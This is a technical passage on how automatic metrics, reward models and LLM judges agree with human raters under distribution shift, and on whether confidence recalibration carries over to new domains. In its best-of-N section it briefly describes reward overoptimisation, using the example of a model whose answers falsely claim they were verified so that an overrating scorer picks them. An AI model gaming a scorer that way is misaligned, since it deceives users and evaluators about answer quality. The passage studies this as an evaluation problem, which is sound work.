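| Shift | What the tester changes | What the tester keeps fixed |
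|---|---|---|
| New subject or language | The prompts or source texts | The systems that write the outputs, the raters and their instructions |
| New kind of output | The systems, or the style they write in | The prompts, the raters and their instructions |
| Superficial rewording | The wording or layout | The meaning, and so which output people should prefer |
| Optimisation against the scorer | How hard the system searches for high scores | The prompts, the underlying system and the raters |

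To test a metric on a new subject, such as legal translation, the tester runs the systems from the original test on legal texts and asks the original raters to judge the results. Testing a new language is harder because few people can judge both languages, so the tester has to measure how well raters agree in each language. To test a new kind of output, the tester keeps the prompts and adds answers from a system not in the scorer's training data. Reworded text usually needs no new preference labels, but people should check a sample to confirm that the meaning hasn't changed.

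### Why a fall in raw agreement proves little

Suppose a metric agrees with people on 80% of pairs of news translations, and people agree with one another on 85%. On legal translations, the figures are 70% and 72%. The metric's agreement with people is 10 points lower on legal text, but the gap between the two rates is 2 points instead of 5. The metric may judge legal text as well as it judges news, or better, while people's judgments are harder to predict.

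People might agree less because the legal translations are closer in quality, or because the raters know less about law. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement among human annotators varies substantially with the language pair, the subject and the rating method. Agreement fell most when annotators marked detailed errors, and in languages with little available data.

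If each of the four percentages in the example is based on 1,000 independent pairs, the 10-point fall is more than five standard errors, but the 3-point change in distance is only about one. The smaller change would reach two standard errors with about 3,000 pairs in each domain.

Raw agreement still matters to anyone who relies on the metric's confidence. If the metric gives 80% confidence in both domains, but readers agree with it 80% of the time on news and 70% on legal text, it is calibrated on news and overconfident by 10 points on legal text, even if it comes close to the human ceiling there. The ceiling shows how much a better metric could improve, but users need raw agreement to know how often a reader will disagree with the metric.

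### Translation metrics in new domains

*Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested whether metrics trained on WMT ratings also work on biomedical text. The study collected about 25,000 judgements of translations by 21 systems in 11 language directions. All 46 annotators had experience with biomedical texts, and two to four worked on each language pair. The table shows how well some of the metrics ranked single translations, measured by Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order.

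| Metric | How it works | WMT | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Formula | 0.134 | 0.213 |
| ChrF | Formula | 0.151 | 0.192 |
| TER | Formula | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| BERTScore | Language model, no human ratings | 0.216 | 0.227 |
| COMET (2021, direct assessment) | Trained on WMT ratings | 0.309 | 0.284 |
| COMET (2021, MQM) | Trained on WMT ratings | 0.328 | 0.249 |
| BLEURT | Trained on human ratings | 0.214 | 0.100 |

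Differences between the two sets of translations affect the correlations. Annotators found no errors in 72% of the biomedical segments, against 45% of the WMT ones, but the errors in the biomedical segments were more serious. Zouhar and colleagues therefore compared each metric with the average of the three formulas, which aren't trained on any domain. The MQM version of COMET beat that average by 0.19 on WMT but only 0.08 on biomedical text, while BERTScore's lead barely changed.

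The size of this effect depends on the baseline, because BLEU improved on biomedical text while TER got worse. COMET's lead shrinks from 0.19 to 0.04 over BLEU, but only from 0.19 to 0.15 over TER. COMET's direct assessment version remained the best metric on biomedical text, so the result doesn't justify going back to BLEU, though it is a reason to expect less of trained metrics in new domains.

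Adding 6,000 biomedical judgements to COMET's training data raised its correlation on biomedical text from 0.287 to 0.328, and adding only 1,000 raised it to 0.313. COMET can therefore learn to judge such text, though some of the gain may come from learning the annotators' habits, since the training and test labels came from the same project.

One annotator rated all the translations of a given document, so the data can't be used to compare the metrics directly with a human ceiling. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) designed *Who Watches the Watchmen?* to allow that comparison. They had several annotators mark errors in translations by the same six systems in three domains. The metrics had been trained on news but not on the other two domains, which were technical. The annotators stayed the same within each of the three language pairs and produced 18,800 annotations in all.

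The metrics' apparent success on the new domains, with segment-level agreement of up to 0.69, largely disappeared once Schmidt and colleagues accounted for differences between the annotators. Averaging the annotations raised agreement among people by up to 0.11.

A little arithmetic shows how noisy labels can hide a decline. If raters' errors are independent of one another and of the metric's, then

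correlation with one rater = correlation with the consensus × √(correlation between two raters)

Suppose a metric's correlation with the consensus is 0.80 on news and 0.70 on chemistry, while the correlation between two raters is 0.49 on news and 0.64 on chemistry. The metric's correlation with a single rater is then 0.80 × √0.49 = 0.56 on news and 0.70 × √0.64 = 0.56 on chemistry. The metric is worse on chemistry, but this doesn't show in the single-rater correlation because the chemistry raters are more consistent. This is the reverse of the legal example, where less consistent raters made a metric look worse than it was.

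Schmidt and colleagues report the clearest shortfall on chemistry, with agreement of "0.78–0.83 vs. 0.96". They call both figures inter-annotator agreement, but the sentence contrasts metrics with humans, so the lower range appears to be the metrics' agreement with people and 0.96 the agreement between people. On that reading, the metrics fell short by 0.13 to 0.18. These figures are higher than the best segment-level result of 0.69, so they probably come from a different calculation and shouldn't be compared with it. Attributing the shortfall to the new domain also requires comparing it with the same metrics' shortfall on news.

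Metrics can do even worse on unusual kinds of language. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) tested Russian-to-English translation of memes and found near-zero or negative correlations between three neural metrics and human scores. The metrics tended to give higher scores to literal translations, while the human scorer preferred translations that a model had written with the help of an analysis of the meme. The human scores seem to come from one person, so these correlations can't be compared with the level of agreement between human scorers.

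### Scores that mean different things in different languages

Developers of multilingual translation systems often average a metric's scores across languages, which assumes that equally good translations get equal scores in every language. *XQ-MEval* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by building translations with a known number of errors.

1. They took 102 English sentences with high-quality translations into nine languages, from Chinese and German to Lao and Sinhala.
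2. GPT-4o inserted single serious errors into the translations, such as a missing phrase or a wrong meaning.
3. Native speakers removed the faulty examples. Six languages had two reviewers, and Lao, Vietnamese and Sinhala had one.
4. The researchers combined the remaining errors to make versions of each translation with zero to five errors.

They then compared average scores across languages for translations with the same number of errors. For COMET-22, the standard deviation across languages was 2.5% of the mean score with one error and 7.6% with five. For xCOMET, a larger model in the same family, it rose from 10% to 29%. With five errors, CometKiwi varied least, at 3.8%. These percentages shouldn't be used to rank the metrics, because adding a constant to all of a metric's scores would change its percentage without changing the score gaps between translations.

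Scores also fell at different rates in different languages as the number of errors grew. This matters more for calibration than a constant difference between languages, which cancels out when the metric compares two translations into the same language. If one error lowers the score twice as much in Lao as in French, the same score gap reflects half as many errors in Lao. A threshold or fitted link from one language may then fail in another, even though Kocmi and colleagues found similar agreement for translation into and out of English.

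The proposed remedy is to subtract each language's mean score and divide by its standard deviation:

z = (score − language mean) / language standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation have to come from translations with the same mix of quality in every language. If a developer used the system's own output, and its French translations were better than its Lao ones, the formula would erase that difference. With all nine languages, the correction raised COMET-22's rank correlation with the known quality of single translations from 0.42 to 0.48, and CometKiwi's from 0.44 to 0.45. The correction and the test used the same collection of translations, so the gain may be smaller on other text.

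The quality labels are counts of inserted errors, not human ratings. The four error types make up 46% of the errors in existing MQM data, and annotators said combining several could look unnatural. Liu, Qu and colleagues show that metrics score the same number of errors differently across languages, but readers of those languages might also find some of the errors more serious than others.

### Reworded inputs

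If two answers keep their meaning, rewording them shouldn't change which one people prefer. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten reward models on pairs from RewardBench altered with 28 kinds of change. Some changes added quotation marks or spaces, some imitated typing errors or paraphrased the text, and others targeted code, mathematics or safety.

In RewardBench's mathematics examples, every correct solution put its final answer in a typeset box and every wrong one put it under an "Answer" heading, so a model could tell them apart by format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. Of the seven models that output scores directly, the one with the highest original accuracy no longer ranked first after 18 of the 28 changes.

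Wu and colleagues kept RewardBench's original labels after changing the text, which isn't justified for every change. They checked the paraphrases only on a small scale. Another change shifts every letter in the prompt 13 places through the alphabet, and most human raters couldn't read the result. Failing that test doesn't show that a model disagrees with people about text they would actually see.

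Reworded pairs can also reveal overconfidence without any human labels. If the preferred answer stays the same but the scorer's verdict flips, exactly one of its two verdicts is wrong. A scorer that flips on a share f of pairs therefore satisfies

average accuracy over both versions ≤ 1 − f/2

A scorer that reverses its ranking on 20% of pairs after rewording can be right at most 90% of the time, so an average confidence of 95% would be too high. This limit doesn't count pairs the scorer gets wrong both before and after rewording, so real accuracy could be much lower.

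Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For a response y with human rating s and a paraphrase y′, they minimised

loss = (r(y) − s)² + α × (r(y) − r(y′))²

where α sets the importance of consistency. On ordinary chat, the new model's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 82.6% after the changes, while a model with standard training fell from 93.6% to 78.3%. The benefit extended to changes that were unlike paraphrasing. On safety, the new model also lost less accuracy, but it remained less accurate than the standard model after the changes (73.1% against 75.3%), so a smaller drop doesn't always mean a better scorer.

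### New prompts and new responses

A reward model's input includes a prompt and a response, and either can be unfamiliar. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a small reward model trained to judge English summaries, using machine translation to put the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The labels were people's choices between the English originals. The last column of the table is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals average confidence if the model was overconfident throughout.

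| What was translated | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% | 87% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% | 86% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84% |

Translating the prompts lowered confidence more than accuracy, so calibration improved. Translating the responses lowered accuracy by almost 7 points, but the model stayed nearly as confident. Machine translation may have blurred some differences between the summaries. Measuring how much translation also lowered human agreement would require new labels from French, Spanish or German readers.

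LeVine and colleagues then inserted, deleted or replaced random words. With moderate changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence. With extreme changes, confidence fell closer to accuracy, and calibration became better than on the original text. A scorer can be well calibrated on nonsense by assigning about 50% confidence to everything, so this improvement isn't a sign of good judgement. It's also unclear whether the original preferences still apply to summaries full of random words.

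They also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone, using

alarm = −log(e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The alarm rises when both scores are low. When one translated pair was compared with one original pair, the alarm was higher for the translated pair 73% of the time if only the responses were translated, and 63% of the time if only the prompts were. The alarm may be weak partly because its formula depends on the overall level of the scores, which training leaves arbitrary.

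*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a later survey, also reports lower accuracy on unfamiliar responses. It reports that implicit reward models, which derive a score from a language model's own probabilities instead of a separate scoring layer, lose up to 7% of their accuracy on responses from a different language model.

A small shift from the training data can reduce a reward model's accuracy more than an extreme one. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested 69 shifts and found that reward models handled extreme ones remarkably well but often failed on small, targeted changes, such as a prompt that offered $100 for a wrong answer. Even the better training methods scored near or below chance on six of 15 such shifts. One explanation is that reward models tend to favour text to which a language model assigns a high probability. This often leads to the right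 choice on a new subject, but it fails when the instructions call for something unusual.

*RMGAP* tests whether a reward model can follow such instructions. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles and a prompt written so that only one of them fits. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The developers' wording of each prompt determines the intended answer, so the 49% doesn't measure agreement with a panel.

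Testers can also search for the cases on which two scorers disagree most. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) rewrote benchmark prompts into harder versions and collected five responses to each of 1,000 prompts. For each pair of models among ten reward models, they chose the ten response pairs on which the two models' score gaps differed most, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which response was better. Agreement with Claude ranged from 92% for an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters to 25% for a newer one with 8 billion, even though the newer model had ranked much higher on RewardBench 2.

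When two models choose opposite answers, one of them has to lose, and the average over all ten models was 50%, so the newer model's 25% doesn't mean that it is usually wrong. To compare gaps, Luo and colleagues rescaled each model's scores using that model's highest and lowest values. If a few extreme scores shrink one model's other gaps, the search will mostly find pairs on which the other model is very confident, which gives that other model an advantage. The method is an efficient way to find disagreements for people to judge, but Claude's verdicts can't show how often people would agree with each model.

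### When the scorer chooses the outputs

Best-of-N sampling creates a shift even when the prompts and the language model stay the same. Suppose people judge answers by their true quality, and each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error. Quality and error are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On random pairs, the errors average zero and the scorer agrees with people 75% of the time.

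Now the scorer picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers. On average, the winner's score is 2.5 points above the mean, but its quality is only 1.25 points above. The other 1.25 points are error, because an answer is more likely to win if the scorer overrates it. People agree with the scorer's order of the top two answers only about 63% of the time. A tester who had measured 75% agreement on random pairs would therefore overestimate the scorer's accuracy on the top answers, which matter most.

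This drop doesn't necessarily mean the scorer is miscalibrated. The top two answers usually have similar scores, so a scorer whose confidence correctly reflects the gap would average about 63% confidence in its choice between them. Calibration fails when the scorer's errors are concentrated among its highest scores. Suppose 1% of a model's answers include a false claim that someone has verified them, and the scorer rewards this claim so heavily that such an answer always wins. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one, so these answers can lower ranking accuracy on random pairs by at most 2 points. But 15% of batches of 16 answers contain at least one, as do 47% of batches of 64, and the scorer always picks one from those batches with near certainty.

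Reinforcement learning worsens the problem because the language model learns to write more of the answers the scorer overrates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward model's generalisation gap as the difference between how well it predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the outputs of the model optimised against it. A test on held-out preference data measures only how well it predicts preferences on the training distribution.

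In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised harder against a small model, its score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. In 2024, Coste and colleagues found that using ensembles of reward models reduces this problem, though Eisenstein and colleagues found that it doesn't eliminate it.

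Testing how well a scorer selects answers requires people to judge its picks. For each prompt, the tester draws 64 answers from one language model and uses the scorer to pick the best of the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. Raters then compare each pick with a separately drawn random answer, without knowing which is which. If the scorer's confidence in its picks keeps rising with the number of answers while raters' preference for them levels off or falls, the scorer is increasingly picking answers that it overrates.

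## Correcting confidence and checking that the correction carries over

A tester can often correct an overconfident scorer's confidence without retraining the scorer. Recalibration uses labelled cases to fit a function that converts the scorer's raw confidence into one that better matches how often people agree. This takes few resources, but the function is fitted to the texts and raters that produced those labels, and it can make the confidence worse for other texts or raters.

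### Three corrections

Temperature scaling has one constant, the temperature T. It works on the log-odds of a confidence p, which is log(p / (1 − p)):

corrected confidence = σ(log-odds of p / T)

In a Bradley-Terry reward model, the log-odds is the score gap, so the correction divides every gap by the temperature T. A temperature above 1 moves all confidences towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them away from it. The tester chooses the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled cases. For the large-gap scorer, which has 62% agreement at gaps of 5, that temperature is about 10, and dividing by it makes the gaps match the small-gap scorer's.

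In the 1,000-pair example, a temperature of 2 removes most of the overconfidence.

| Raw confidence | Corrected confidence | Agreement rate | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 52.5% | 52% | +0.5 points |
| 65% | 57.7% | 58% | −0.3 points |
| 75% | 63.4% | 65% | −1.6 points |
| 85% | 70.4% | 71% | −0.6 points |
| 95% | 81.3% | 79% | +2.3 points |

The correction lowers ECE from 0.10 to about 0.01 and the Brier score from 0.2307 to 0.2187, close to the 0.2185 that a perfect correction would give. Ranking accuracy stays at 65%. Some language models need their confidence lowered much more. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of models that moderate content, the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A temperature of 9.0 lowers a confidence of 99% to 62%.

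Platt scaling adds a second constant:

corrected confidence = σ(a × log-odds of p + b)

Here a has the same effect as 1/T, and b moves all the confidences up or down. The best values for the 1,000-pair example are about 0.46 for a and 0.05 for b, which give nearly the same correction as a temperature of 2.

The offset b matters when people agree with less than half of a scorer's confident verdicts. Suppose a judge model rates the politeness of emails from 0 to 100 and gives 90% confidence that each rating is within 10 points of the human one, but only 30% are. Temperature scaling can't lower 90% below 50%, but Platt scaling, which includes b, can lower it to 30%. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) reports this problem on texts that people had rated for qualities such as politeness and formality. One small DeepSeek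 model had an average ECE of 0.695. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.274 and Platt scaling to 0.024.

They nevertheless prefer temperature scaling, because Platt scaling squeezed most confidences into a narrow band around the average agreement rate. But Platt scaling had the better Brier score in their results, at 0.170 versus 0.252 for temperature scaling. The narrow band mostly suggests that the model's raw confidence did little to distinguish right ratings from wrong ones.

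Isotonic regression has no fixed formula. It finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as raw confidence rises.

1. The tester sorts the labelled cases by raw confidence and gives each one its own label, 1 or 0, as a starting value.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the tester merges the two and gives both their average.
3. The tester repeats this, merging whole blocks where necessary, until the values never fall.

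If people had agreed with 62% of the verdicts at 65% confidence and 58% of those at 75%, isotonic regression would give both groups 60%. In the example, the agreement rates already rise from group to group, so isotonic regression uses them unchanged as the corrected confidence, and ECE on these pairs is zero. That zero doesn't show how well the correction works on other pairs, because isotonic regression has fitted chance variation in the labels as well as the real pattern. Temperature and Platt scaling have the same problem to a lesser degree, so the tester should always test the corrected confidence on cases that weren't used to fit it.

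### Why the ranking stays the same

If the correction is an increasing function, higher inputs give higher outputs, so a scorer that rates text A above text B still does so afterward. The verdicts with the highest confidence before the correction also have the highest confidence after it. Temperature scaling also leaves a confidence of 50% unchanged, so the scorer prefers the same text in every pair.

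The other two methods have small exceptions. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, Platt scaling turns a confidence of 55% into 43%. The verdict keeps its place in the ranking, but a program that treats 43% as a preference for the other text will reverse the verdict. Isotonic regression can give two different scores the same corrected value, which creates ties.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, applied 17 correction methods to judge models' ratings on five datasets that people had rated. The median rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction, even though some of the methods can change the order of the ratings. The best method overall matched percentiles. For example, if a judge's rating of 4 was at the 60th percentile of its ratings, the method replaced it with the human rating at the 60th percentile. This reduced the typical gap between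 the judge's rating and the human one from about 0.77 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale.

### How many labels a correction needs

Temperature scaling needs the fewest labels because it has only one constant to estimate. On pairs like those in the example, the estimated temperature would typically fall between 1.9 and 2.3 with 1,000 labels, and between 1.6 and 3.0 with 100. With 16 labels, it could easily fall between 1.2 and 8.6. An estimate that rough helps a scorer whose confidence is far off but could harm one that needs only a slight correction.

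Platt scaling needs more labels, and isotonic regression needs the most because it estimates a whole curve. Mukherjee and colleagues tried rescaling judge models' ratings with two constants and found the result unreliable with fewer than about 40 human-rated examples. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which combined the verdicts of several judges, recommends Platt scaling when labels are scarce.

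Large numbers of labels bring little further benefit. Subasic and colleagues found that, for methods that fit all their labels at once, using ten times as many labels reduced the average error by only 4.3%. Methods that update after each label were about 5–6% worse at 200 labels than at the best point in the same run. The choice of dataset mattered more than the method or the number of labels. Every method did worst on a dataset where each item had its own grading criteria.

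The labels used to choose the temperature also matter. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) chose temperatures for small language models using either single "correct" labels or the full distribution of 100 people's answers to each ChaosNLI item. The temperatures based on the full distribution were 2.2 to 3.5 times as high and gave every model a lower Brier score against the human answers. The temperatures based on single labels therefore left the models too confident on items that divide people. However, only the full-distribution temperatures were chosen using items from the same collection as the test items, which may explain part of the difference.

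### One correction or several

A single correction assumes that a given raw confidence means the same thing for every kind of text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the same reward score may imply different quality for a coding question and a creative writing prompt. Suppose that when a scorer is 80% confident, people agree with 90% of its verdicts on code and 60% of its verdicts on poems. If the two are equally common, a single correction will change the 80% to about 75%, which is 15 points too low for code and 15 points too high for poems.

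Liu, Brahma and Henao (2026), in *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization*, fit a separate isotonic curve for each group of similar texts.

1. A language model turns each document and its summary into a list of numbers that represents their content.
2. A clustering algorithm puts documents and summaries with similar numbers into the same group.
3. Within each group, isotonic regression links the metric's raw scores to the target scores.
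4. For a new summary, the program finds the nearest group and applies that group's curve.

They tested the method on six qualities of a summary, such as completeness and fluency, and it had the lowest or joint-lowest ECE on all six. But the targets were scores from two other automatic metrics, so these results don't show agreement with people. In a smaller test, they corrected a judge model's scores to match human ratings of faithfulness. ECE fell from 0.017 to 0.007. The paper's text says the Brier score also improved, but it worsened from 0.052 to 0.060. An older method, which also groups similar texts but replaces scores with simple averages, lowered both ECE and the Brier score.

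In the summarisation tests, Liu and colleagues compared their method with that older one and with no correction, but not with one isotonic curve for all the texts, so the results don't show how much the grouping helped. Grouping also requires enough labels in each group to fit a separate curve, and the correction no longer preserves the overall ranking. For example, a news summary's score might fall from 0.70 to 0.60 while a medical summary's rises from 0.68 to 0.75, which is an improvement only if both curves are right.

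Subasic and colleagues similarly recommend a separate correction for each task or grading criterion. This is practical when a team knows in advance which tasks its scorer will face. Otherwise, the team has to use a correction that wasn't made for the task being scored.

### Moving a correction to a new domain

Suppose a tester fits a temperature of 2 to the example scorer on the original 1,000 pairs, then applies it in a domain where the scorer's raw confidences are already correct. The correction lowers 95% to 81% and 85% to 70%, raising ECE from 0 to 0.10. The scorer is now as underconfident in the new domain as it originally was overconfident in the old one.

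Afrin and Shihab tested how often this happens. They took 40 items from each of eight domains, including school mathematics, general knowledge, summarisation and programming. A small language model answered them. Judge models were given a reference answer and stated the probability that each answer was correct. Automatic rules labelled the answers, for instance by comparing final numbers or running the code. In two domains, another small model decided borderline cases. No humans rated the answers, so the study measures confidence in correctness rather than in human agreement.

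Each transfer fits a correction for one judge on one domain and tests it on another. The main test used eight judges and 56 ordered pairs of domains, giving 448 transfers. Adding five more judges and repeating the main test with answers from a second model brought the total to 13 judges and 1,176 transfers. The table shows the average results for the main 448. A transfer counts as worse if the correction raised the Brier score in the new domain.

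| Correction | Labels used to fit it | Change in Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 16 from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |
| Temperature | 168 from the seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 24 from one other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt | 16 from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Isotonic | 24 from one other domain | −0.078 | 33% |
| Platt | 24 from one other domain | −0.052 | 34% |

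The first and last rows, whose contrast Afrin and Shihab emphasise, differ in both the method and the source of the labels. Using labels from the new domain improved Platt scaling's result by 0.084 and temperature scaling's by only 0.024. Platt scaling transfers poorly because its offset reflects how often answers were right in the old domain. If only 10% of the programs worked there, the offset lowers almost every confidence towards 10%, which is far too low in a domain where 80% of answers are right. A fifth of the Platt corrections from other domains gave nearly the same confidence to every answer.

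The improvements also look larger than they are, because the raw confidences were so poor. Their average Brier score was 0.414, and always predicting 50% would have cut it by 0.164, to 0.25, without any labels. Temperature scaling with 16 labels cut it by 0.171, to 0.243. Most of its benefit may therefore have come from moving extreme confidences towards 50%, which an imprecise temperature can do almost as well as a precise one.

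When a second model wrote the answers, temperature scaling with 16 labels again did best, cutting the Brier score by 0.155 and making 5% of cases worse. Platt scaling fitted on another domain hurt judges that had better raw confidences. It raised the Brier score by 0.018 on average for four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, making 55% of cases worse, and by 0.052 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Platt scaling with 16 labels from the new domain still helped, lowering the score by 0.118 for the four judges and 0.052 for Claude.

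Claude was the only large commercial model in the study, and the models that wrote the answers had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Each domain had 40 items and each test used only 24 of them, so an individual case could easily count as worse by chance. The averages are more reliable, but they all draw on the same eight domains.

### Why the accuracy difference is a poor warning

The difference in accuracy between two domains may not reliably predict whether a correction will carry over. Afrin and Shihab found a correlation of only 0.25 between this difference and the change in Brier score after Platt scaling, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With the second model's answers, the correlation was 0.09. The first correlation would have been 0.44 if they had calculated the accuracy difference from the same labels they used to measure the outcome, because an unlucky run of wrong answers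 would then have increased both.

They also prove that the accuracy difference can't settle the question, however many labels the team has.

1. In the old domain, a judge gives half the answers 25% and half 75%. Of those given 25%, a quarter are right, and of those given 75%, three quarters are. The judge is perfectly calibrated, and half of all the answers are right.
2. The first new domain is exactly the same. The accuracy difference is zero and so is the calibration error.
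3. In the second new domain, the rates are reversed. Three quarters of the answers given 25% are right, and a quarter of those given 75%. Half of all the answers are still right, so the accuracy difference is again zero. But every confidence is now wrong by 50 points, so the calibration error is one half.

A second proof shows that no method can guarantee good calibration without either labels from the new domain or assumptions about it.

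1. Imagine a new domain in which every case looks the same and gets the same score.
2. There are two possibilities: 25% of the cases are right, or 75% are.
3. Without labels, the data look identical either way, so any method must give the same confidence in both.
4. The two rates are 50 points apart, so that confidence is at least 25 points from one of them. The calibration error is therefore at least one quarter in one of the two possible domains.

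Both examples are extreme, and real domains may rarely behave like this. But they show that the team needs some evidence about the new domain beyond its accuracy and its unlabelled texts.

The accuracy difference can still prove that some corrections have failed. Calibration error is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so a correction that leaves average confidence at 80% in a domain with 50% accuracy has an error of at least 0.30. Afrin and Shihab turned this into a statistical test that guards against false alarms. In simulations, it caught only 13% of the bad corrections with 1,024 labels from the new domain, and none with 256. A handful of new labels is better used to fit a correction than to test one.

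### When reweighting old data works

Reweighting tries to make old labelled data resemble the new domain. Each old case gets a weight:

weight = how common such cases are in the new domain / how common they are in the old one

Suppose a judge gives 80% confidence to every verdict and is right about 90% of short answers and 60% of long ones. In the old domain, 80% of answers are short, so the judge is right 84% of the time. In the new domain, only 20% are short. Each short answer from the old domain therefore gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and each long one gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The weighted agreement rate is 66%, the same as the rate in the new domain, and the tester can calculate it without any new labels.

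This works if the judge is right equally often on the same kind of case in both domains, and if every kind of case in the new domain also occurs in the old one. No set of weights can help if people's standards for long answers differ between the domains, or if the old data contain no long answers. Afrin and Shihab prove that when both conditions hold, the weighted average of any loss on the old data equals its average in the new domain, so the correction that minimises one also minimises the other.

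Their experiment didn't meet the second condition. They estimated the weights from the words in each question, and a simple classifier could tell the old domain's questions from the new one's almost perfectly. With no usable overlap, the weights were nearly equal, and the 24 old cases still counted as about 23.9. Reweighted Platt scaling had the same average Brier score as ordinary Platt scaling, 0.362. The program did work on artificial data that met both conditions, where reweighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. Describing the cases by something other than vocabulary might reveal more overlap between real domains, but Afrin and Shihab didn't test this.

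### Fixed thresholds and new systems

Recalibration can also change decisions, even though it preserves the ranking. If a program accepts every answer with a confidence of at least 50%, lowering all the confidences makes it accept fewer. To keep the same decisions, the team has to apply the same correction to the threshold.

Afrin and Shihab measured the effect with a fixed threshold of 50% and a penalty of 0.5 for each answer that the program didn't accept. They fitted Platt scaling on all the domains except the one in use. The expected penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728, and the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%. The size of this increase is hard to interpret because, if the penalty for each wrong acceptance were 1, the total with 37% accepted could be at most 0.63 × 0.5 + 0.37 = 0.685. The calculation must have used a larger penalty for mistakes or included another penalty.

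A correction can also fail within one domain when it moves from one answering system to another. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of system A's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. From these rates, a tester can work out A's true accuracy:

accuracy = (share accepted − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40)

If half of A's answers are right, the judge accepts 65% of all A's answers, and the formula correctly estimates A's accuracy at 50%. System B is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts only 20% of its wrong answers, so the judge accepts 62% of B's answers overall. Applying A's formula to B gives an accuracy of 44%, which makes B look worse than A even though it is better.

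Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal on biology questions with known answers. One judge accepted right answers 38 percentage points more often than wrong ones for one model, but only 9 points more often for the other. A team comparing systems this way should therefore check the judge's error rates on labelled answers from each system.

### Tests on human judgements

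The closest test with human raters comes from *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026), which studies six metrics of how similar two sentences are. Tacheny fitted Platt scaling, isotonic regression and a third curve to each metric, using 5,749 sentence pairs that people had rated. On new pairs from the same benchmark, all 18 corrected versions had an ECE between 0.013 and 0.039. Tacheny then applied the same corrections to two other datasets, whose raters had followed different instructions.

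| Test data | ECE before correction | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs, same benchmark | 0.042–0.359 | 0.013–0.039 |
| First dataset with other instructions | 0.041–0.262 | 0.064–0.111 |
| Second dataset with other instructions | 0.031–0.357 | 0.079–0.140 |

On both of the other datasets, the correction improved the three metrics with the worst raw scores and harmed the three with the best. Afrin and Shihab's stronger judges showed the same pattern. Applying a correction to a new dataset is a reasonable risk when raw confidence is terrible, but not when it is already decent.

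All six metrics erred in the same direction after the move, which suggests that the cause was the data rather than the metrics. The original raters were asked to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, while the new raters were asked whether they were related, which is a looser standard. The sentences also differed, so the test can't separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the sentences. The target was an average rating, not the probability that a person prefers one text to another.

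Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, come closer to preferences but use a different kind of correction. They trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts from a judge model's internal state whether its verdict is right, using a mix of people's choices between chatbot answers and checks of correctness. They then tested the probes on two benchmarks outside the training data. On JudgeBench, the probes had a lower ECE than the judges' stated percentages for all eight judges. On RewardBench, where the judges were more accurate, the probes' confidence was too low, and their ECE was higher for all eight. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, for example, the probe's ECE was 0.077 against 0.145 on JudgeBench, but 0.067 against 0.045 on RewardBench. The benchmark labels mostly record correctness or a verifiably better answer, so this isn't a test on new human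 preferences either.

In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) tested corrections on tasks that hadn't been used to fit them, all within a single survey. Workers had rated AI-written answers to tasks from their own occupations on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant usable without edits. Isotonic regression brought each judge model's average rating to within 0.003 points of the workers' average. But the share of answers with corrected ratings of at least 7 was still wrong by a median of 10.7 percentage points.

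This happened because a correction that predicts the average rating pulls individual ratings towards the middle, which moves many of them across the threshold. Fitting the probability that a worker would rate the answer 7 or higher reduced the error to at most 0.1 points. Using the same probability for every answer, regardless of the judge's output, did about as well, so the small error doesn't show that the judge's output distinguished usable answers from unusable ones.

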